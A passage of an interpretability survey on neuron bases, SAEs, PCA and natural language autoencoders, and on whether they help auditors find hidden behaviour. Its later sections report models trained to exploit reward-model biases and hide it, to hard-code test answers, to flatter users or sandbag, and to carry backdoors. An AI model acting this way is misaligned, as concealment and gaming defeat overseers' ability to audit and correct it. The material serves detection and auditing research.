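Here "no units" means that every unit is set to its average value. Completeness uses the same formula but sets the circuit's units to their averages and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

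Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs used the MLP's output, W_out h, which is in the residual stream's coordinates. Using the neuron activations, h, instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The matrix W_out is the only difference between the two, and h is the one in a privileged basis. This is good evidence that the choice of axes matters, though it doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because W_out also compresses the neurons into fewer coordinates.

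The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those built from SAE latents because of how Arora and colleagues had scored the units. They had averaged gradients at ten points between the two sentences of a pair, which gives noisy estimates in deep models. A method called RelP instead replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the given sentence, and needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neuron circuits were about as sparse as SAE circuits.

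They also traced how the model answers a question that takes two steps, from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented each step, and changing them changed the answer. But in both experiments the researchers chose the behaviour in advance, and even a small circuit may contain neurons that no one can describe.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

The standard objection to neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) studied a small one-layer model and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

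Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped to find some of the original examples. The essay's best-known estimate concerns neuron poles. In many recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two terms:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and g and u are the neuron's two reading directions. The product can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often along with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

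In the essay, Cammarata also attributes the messy neurons in InceptionV1 to architectural problems that overloaded the later layers and weak tools that made them look worse, rather than to superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after newer architectural improvements, with the same network size and training data.

Cammarata trained the improved network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Similarly, the toy networks merged correlated features when space was limited. A neuron for many kinds of car is easy to describe, but an auditor cannot use it alone to tell one kind from another.

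Neurons may also come to detect apparently unrelated things by starting with one and gradually adding others related to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds strongly to the ship and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Counting only the strong responses would give one job, but including the weak ones might give several. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the estimate as a rough guide. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes polysemanticity as widespread, and argues that methods that describe a neuron in a single pass struggle to capture its several concepts.

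In experiments by Colin and colleagues, people recognised learned directions more easily than neurons, which is also a reason for caution about favouring neurons in vision networks. The improved InceptionV1 may be easier to read than the networks they tested, but a study like theirs with independent participants would test this better than an estimate by the person proposing the theory.

### Predicting when a neuron is active

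A stricter approach is to write a description of a neuron and check what it predicts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model used the description to decide whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In the simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's value at each token, and these predictions replaced the real values. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

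The simulation test is the most informative of the three because it measures whether the description captures the information the model uses from the neuron. Detection is easier, since a description such as "place names" could do well against random passages even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. Writing text that strongly activates a neuron doesn't show that the neuron responds to only one concept, because the text can contain several.

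High description scores can also arise without any learned computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for SAEs trained on activations from trained models and from randomised ones, and recommends using randomised baselines routinely. For neurons, the most relevant baseline is a random direction in the same layer. Tigges and colleagues include such baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but the 95% figure compares matching text with random text, so by itself it doesn't show that neurons are easier to describe than other axes.

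Their sparsity experiment depends more directly on the choice of axes. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. If they had first rotated the activations at random, after the nonlinearity, and the new coordinates were roughly Gaussian, the strongest 7.8% of coordinates would have held only about 38% of the activation's squared length. The loss would probably have risen much more. A basis in which a few coordinates account for most of the activations' effect on the model's predictions is useful to an auditor, though those coordinates could still be hard to describe.

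### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may still add the same thing to the residual stream each time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 is active for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't include the name.

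This example comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined neurons' writing directions as well as their inputs. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This supports the case for neurons, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one function, because a neuron could have one meaning when positive and another when negative without ever adding both at once. The "John" neuron also adds one word for two unrelated reasons, so an auditor would need to know the context to explain why it was active.

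Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether the same vector means the same thing throughout the network. An output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. In principle, each layer could use its own rotation of the stream, so that the same vector meant something different in each. But the stream's directions seem to stay fairly stable because every layer adds to the same stream.

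Facts were less localised, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. An auditor could therefore recognise the parts of a fact but would have to combine many of them to explain an answer.

### Weak activations and larger models

The result on weak activations comes from one model, a mixture of experts, which has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. They kept all the neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token.

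A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), counts those neurons too. By that count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When all the neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. It can still do without most of its neurons on any given token, but the result is less striking.

inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose in every family:

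| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that determine the choice between two verb forms, while inneratom-ai counted those needed to preserve the model's predictions in general. An auditor with a specific question may need only a few neurons, but accounting for everything the largest Gemma 3 model does with one token would require examining hundreds of thousands.

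The router may also make some neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed unusually selective when inneratom-ai measured them only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, had almost the same effect, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The effect could be smaller there because routing depends much less on which token is being processed.

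Weak activations could also matter because an average rise in loss can hide severe damage to a few predictions. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058 nats. That could come from an extra 5 nats on about 1.2% of tokens, with no change to the rest.

An earlier attempt to design readable neurons had a similar problem. Its activation function suppressed small activations, which made neurons easier to interpret but made the model's predictions worse. Adding a normalisation step restored performance, but the designers came to believe it did so partly by letting features overlap again in the small activations.

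### Unusual text and complex behaviour

A neuron's description also depends on the texts used to write it. One neuron in Goodfire's study responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a small sample could easily miss. testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* whether the results would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, glitch tokens and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

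Even accurate descriptions of individual neurons may not explain what they do together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task on their own but towards an unrelated task when added together. Each neuron likewise adds a varying amount of one vector, and later layers receive the sum of these vectors. Hewitt trained the steering vectors to produce these effects, so ordinary neurons may rarely behave this way. But the experiments show that labelling each direction is not always enough to predict the effect of a combination.

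Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons help someone find a behaviour in a fine-tuned model without knowing beforehand what it is. This practical test is more relevant to auditing than the number of functions each neuron has.

### Choosing axes by what the next layer uses

Readable neurons would not make the residual stream readable. The 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B contain about 240,000 neurons, which all write into the same 2,304 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs much more compression and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

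The stream has no nonlinearity of its own to fix its axes, but the layers that read it might provide a substitute. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, first whiten the activations, then choose the remaining rotation according to what the next layer uses. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of how much each of the next layer's features changes when one whitened coordinate changes slightly. The new axes are the eigenvectors of

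K = average of JᵀJ

The next layer is very sensitive to changes along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue. The method drops directions with eigenvalues near zero and scales the others by their importance. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, so it can drop a direction that has no effect on the output, even if that direction has high variance.

In the toy layer, whitening left the coordinates (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Suppose the next layer computes 3s₁ and s₂. Then

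K = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

K has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees to match its eigenvectors recovers politeness and temperature. Unlike ICA, this method would work even if both features were Gaussian. But if the next layer used the two features equally, K would be a multiple of the identity matrix and every rotation would be equally good. Because the method starts by whitening, it still can't give correlated concepts their own exact axes.

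Bushnaq and colleagues first tried the Local Interaction Basis (LIB) on five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. These networks represent numbers with waves of different frequencies, so the researchers could check whether each axis tracked a single frequency. LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions with no effect on the answer. In the middle layer, about 3 such directions remained with LIB and 14 with PCA across the five networks. But LIB's axes were no clearer in four of the five networks, where it had as many single-frequency axes as PCA or slightly fewer. It had more overall only because of the fifth network.

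The results were better for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. LIB put the distinction between animals and vehicles almost entirely on one axis in each layer, while PCA spread it over several. The axis in the final layer ranked a vehicle and an animal correctly 93% of the time, compared with 95% for the full classifier. Setting this coordinate to its average for the image's true category, animal or vehicle, raised accuracy over the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some gain is expected because this supplies part of the right answer, but it shows that the network uses the axis to make the distinction. The axis may also carry other information, since the category explained only 54% of its variance.

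Bushnaq and colleagues also removed as many of the weakest interactions between axes in neighbouring layers of these classifiers as they could while keeping accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. LIB needed fewer interactions than PCA in every layer of all five networks.

Little of this carried over to GPT-2 Small. The first four LIB axes tracked a token's position in the text, but so did leading PCA axes, and a random sample of the other LIB axes was hard to interpret. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained its moderate values. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB had only a small and inconsistent advantage. They considered SAE latents easier to interpret than LIB axes, and they suspect that LIB failed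 because language models use more features than a basis has directions.

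## Does a change of basis help an auditor find hidden behaviour?

So far, trials with planted behaviours give little sign that better axes help an auditor find them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) hid behaviours in 56 language models and found that an AI auditor gained little from SAE features and far more from better prompting. *AuditBench* did not include PCA, ICA or whitening, so its evidence about them is indirect. A fixed set of axes looks more useful when the auditor can compare a model with an earlier version of itself.

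### A model with a concealed objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective, then asked four teams who had not been told what it was to investigate the model. The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, a team had to identify the objective behind symptoms such as chocolate in an omelette recipe.

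Three of the four teams succeeded, using SAEs, prompting and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAE features contributed.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked largely as a search engine for incriminating text, which an auditor of a real model may not have. PCA and ICA also get their axes from a sample of activations, so they could have the same weakness.

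### What helped in AuditBench

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, so they could repeat the game hundreds of times for each tool.

The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents that described the behaviour. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to admit it. One method, supervised fine-tuning, used examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other, KTO, also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them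 and two ways of hiding them, there were 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it questioned one model, writing about 25,000 tokens, and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run succeeded if a judge model judged any of the guesses correct. Each tool had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
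| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All the tools in the three best rows work through prompts. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. On average, these tools helped only when a helper model generated many varied prompts for them. In two-thirds of the runs where agents had text completion without the helper, they never used it.

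The SAE tool ran 50 generic prompts through the model and listed the 50 most active latents at each token in one layer. It then kept only the tokens whose latents shared a theme. The tool gave little benefit with any of the four kinds of training, which may be partly because the prompts were generic. A model that misbehaves only when it writes reward functions may show nothing unusual on a general question, and a change of basis cannot reveal information that is missing from the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also used existing SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, so the dictionary could not have learned anything specific to the planted behaviours.

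SAE features did help in one case the researchers highlight. A model trained on invented documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model with each of two prompting tools, and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation.

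In another case, the agent failed even though the labels were accurate. The SAE features listed for the model that cheated on programming tests included the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, but did not check whether the model was hard-coding the expected answers. So an axis can track the right concept and have a correct description without leading an auditor to the behaviour.

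The type of training mattered about as much as the tool. On models trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO-trained models, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and then with KTO, no tool of any kind beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training produces models most like a future model that hides something, so a tool's success on the easy models should be treated as weak evidence by itself.

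Prompting has limits too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which access to only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on tests.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed. This makes the search much smaller, but it works only if the axes mean the same thing in both versions.

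Neurons are convenient here because fine-tuning leaves each one in its place, so neuron 500 in one model has an obvious counterpart in the other. Refitting PCA can break this correspondence. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 1.01 and 1.00 before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning adds a covariance of just 0.02. The leading axis then turns by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2 × 0.02 / (1.01 − 1.00) = 4

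which is 38 degrees. The activations have hardly changed, but the auditor would see what looks like a new axis. Using the first model's axes for both models avoids this problem. SAEs trained separately on the two models would be harder to compare, since Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on the same model share only some of their latents.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Their test models had backdoors (behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), broad misbehaviour that emerged from narrow training, or traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison located the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they used it to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They also observed that fine-tuning reused neurons' existing functions. If that holds generally,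 an auditor could describe a model's neurons once and keep using the descriptions after fine-tuning.

They also compared neurons with tools that need training. To detect harmful text, they chose neurons by reading the passages that most activated each neuron, its automated description and the words it promoted. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This is encouraging for auditors, who rarely have labelled examples of an undiscovered behaviour.

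Their other case study concerns unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge (here, about cyberattacks). Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge behind a backdoor-like mechanism. A low score on a test of that knowledge would therefore mislead an auditor, and examining the neurons helped show why.

The nearest relative of PCA in this kind of audit works on the weights themselves. Let D be a layer's weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before. A singular value decomposition writes it as

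D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the vectors v are perpendicular reading directions, the vectors u are perpendicular writing directions, and σ gives the size of each change. For an input x, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by Dx, which has covariance DΣDᵀ. If the inputs are white, this is DDᵀ, and the vectors u are exactly the principal axes of the change. Unlike PCA on activations, the calculation needs no text, so it can pick up a change that no sampled prompt would trigger.

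It can also mix two changes in the way that PCA mixes two features. Suppose that fine-tuning taught a layer to add (1, 0) after one trigger and (0.6, 0.8) after another, and that the two triggers have perpendicular reading directions of length one. Then

DDᵀ = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

This is the covariance matrix of the politeness and temperature example, so the singular vectors are again a sum and a difference. An auditor who monitored the first reading direction would notice either trigger but could not tell them apart. That may be enough to raise an alarm, though a description of the direction would be confusing.

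*Watch the Weights* (2025) presents weight differences as an auditing tool and checks several findings against the public fine-tuning data of OLMo, an open model. A LessWrong post, *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, reports that many of the directions in OLMo concerned marketing text and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers found similar material in ShareGPT, a dataset used to fine-tune the model. They had therefore discovered real behaviour that nobody had planted, although it was harmless.

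The post also covers three models that had gone through unlearning. The method detected 36% to 95% of prompts about the unlearned content and falsely flagged about 2% of other prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 concerned the hidden content, a million prompts would contain 100 real cases and produce about 20,000 false alarms. The researchers say they could not rule out backdoors in the models they examined, since their test prompts may not have included the triggers.

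These comparisons may work better on test models than on real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours with small adapters that can change each weight matrix in at most 64 independent directions, which leaves an auditor relatively little to search. They warn that a model fine-tuned for one narrow purpose may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. Other researchers found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the telltale traces in activations. If a behaviour arose during the original training, the auditor may have no earlier version of the model without it to compare against.

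### Describing an activation without axes

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does away with axes altogether. It consists of two modified copies of the language model. One copy, the verbaliser, takes an activation h and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

so the text has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. Rotating h and ĥ together doesn't change this error, so the choice of perpendicular axes has no effect on the score. Whitening would change it, because it gives low-variance directions more weight.

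This objective does not require readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in activations, and further training raised the figure to between 60 and 80%. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French caused only small losses, which suggests that the two copies were not communicating in a hidden code.

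They then returned to the model with the concealed objective, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won only if it established that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers trained an SAE and an NLA at the same layer on generic text that left out the invented documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the NLA and no access to the model's training data won 12 to 15% of the time. Auditors without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

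The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have known biases. In a typical successful run with the NLA, the agent prompted the model until it behaved oddly, then read explanations that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

The NLA's two copies started from the model under investigation, so they already contained some knowledge of the invented study. This gave the NLA an advantage over the SAE, and some of its success may come from that knowledge rather than from the activation it was describing. The advantage is legitimate, because an auditor of a real model could also start from that model, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing axes with words.

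The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model. The output of NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never reward models. Someone comparing two bases at a badly chosen layer could easily conclude that neither works.

The auditor also failed in most runs, succeeding in only 12 to 15%, and every run concerned the same model. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and it did not significantly increase how many of these behaviours they found.

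NLAs have also helped researchers investigate behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages, which led researchers to look for faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

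But the explanations often contain false details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model was reading, broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, but a fixed set of features can help. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An SAE analysis supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the question. SAE features may be more useful for checking such a hypothesis than for coming up with one.

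### Good labels from a network that has learned nothing

Most evidence that a basis is readable comes from descriptions of its axes, and such descriptions can score well even on an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and a judge used each description to decide whether the tokens highlighted in a text matched the latent's activity.

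In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across many layers. The scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each token fresh random noise as its input, even when a word was repeated. Training made a clearer difference in the smallest models.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network still gives the word "after" a similar activation each time it appears, so an SAE can devote a latent to that word. The description 'the word "after"' is then accurate and easy to verify, even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

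The researchers also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent active on only one token scores 0 bits, and one spread evenly over 16 tokens scores 4. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as it would if later layers represented more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone does not show abstraction, because the control with random noise also scored high throughout.

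When testing a claim about a change of basis, comparison with a random network shows whether an axis reflects anything the model learned, while comparison with a random rotation of the trained model shows whether the choice of axes matters. A label can pass both tests and still be useless to an auditor, as the accurate features for programming problems were in AuditBench.

### Testing the basis alone

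None of AuditBench's 13 configurations used PCA, ICA or whitening, and neither did the trial of NLAs. Liu and Han's audit of ICA components tested whether experts could label the axes, but did not include a hidden behaviour for them to find. The tools compared also differed in more than their axes. An SAE differs from plain conversation in its training data, number of directions and the amount of output an agent has to read.

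A direct test would change only the change-of-basis matrix. The same agent would receive the same number of axes, computed from the same prompts and with labels written by the same model. The axes would be the layer's original coordinates in one condition, and would come from a random rotation, PCA or ICA in the others. If PCA did no better than the random rotation, its success at compression would not matter for the audit.

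AuditBench is about large enough for this test. With 896 runs per condition and success rates near 35%, the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about 2.3 percentage points if the runs are independent, so the test could reliably detect differences of about 5 or 6 points. Some of the behaviours would be a poor choice, however. Four of the models withhold information when users might harm animals, and plain conversation already revealed this in 60 of the 64 runs on them, which leaves little room for better axes to help.

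The laboratories best placed to run such a test have moved away from describing whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term plan to decompose models into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

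Urgency is one of Lindsey's reasons for the change in priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an auditor who reads only the text may miss more. The change alone is therefore not evidence that decomposing a network into readable parts has failed.
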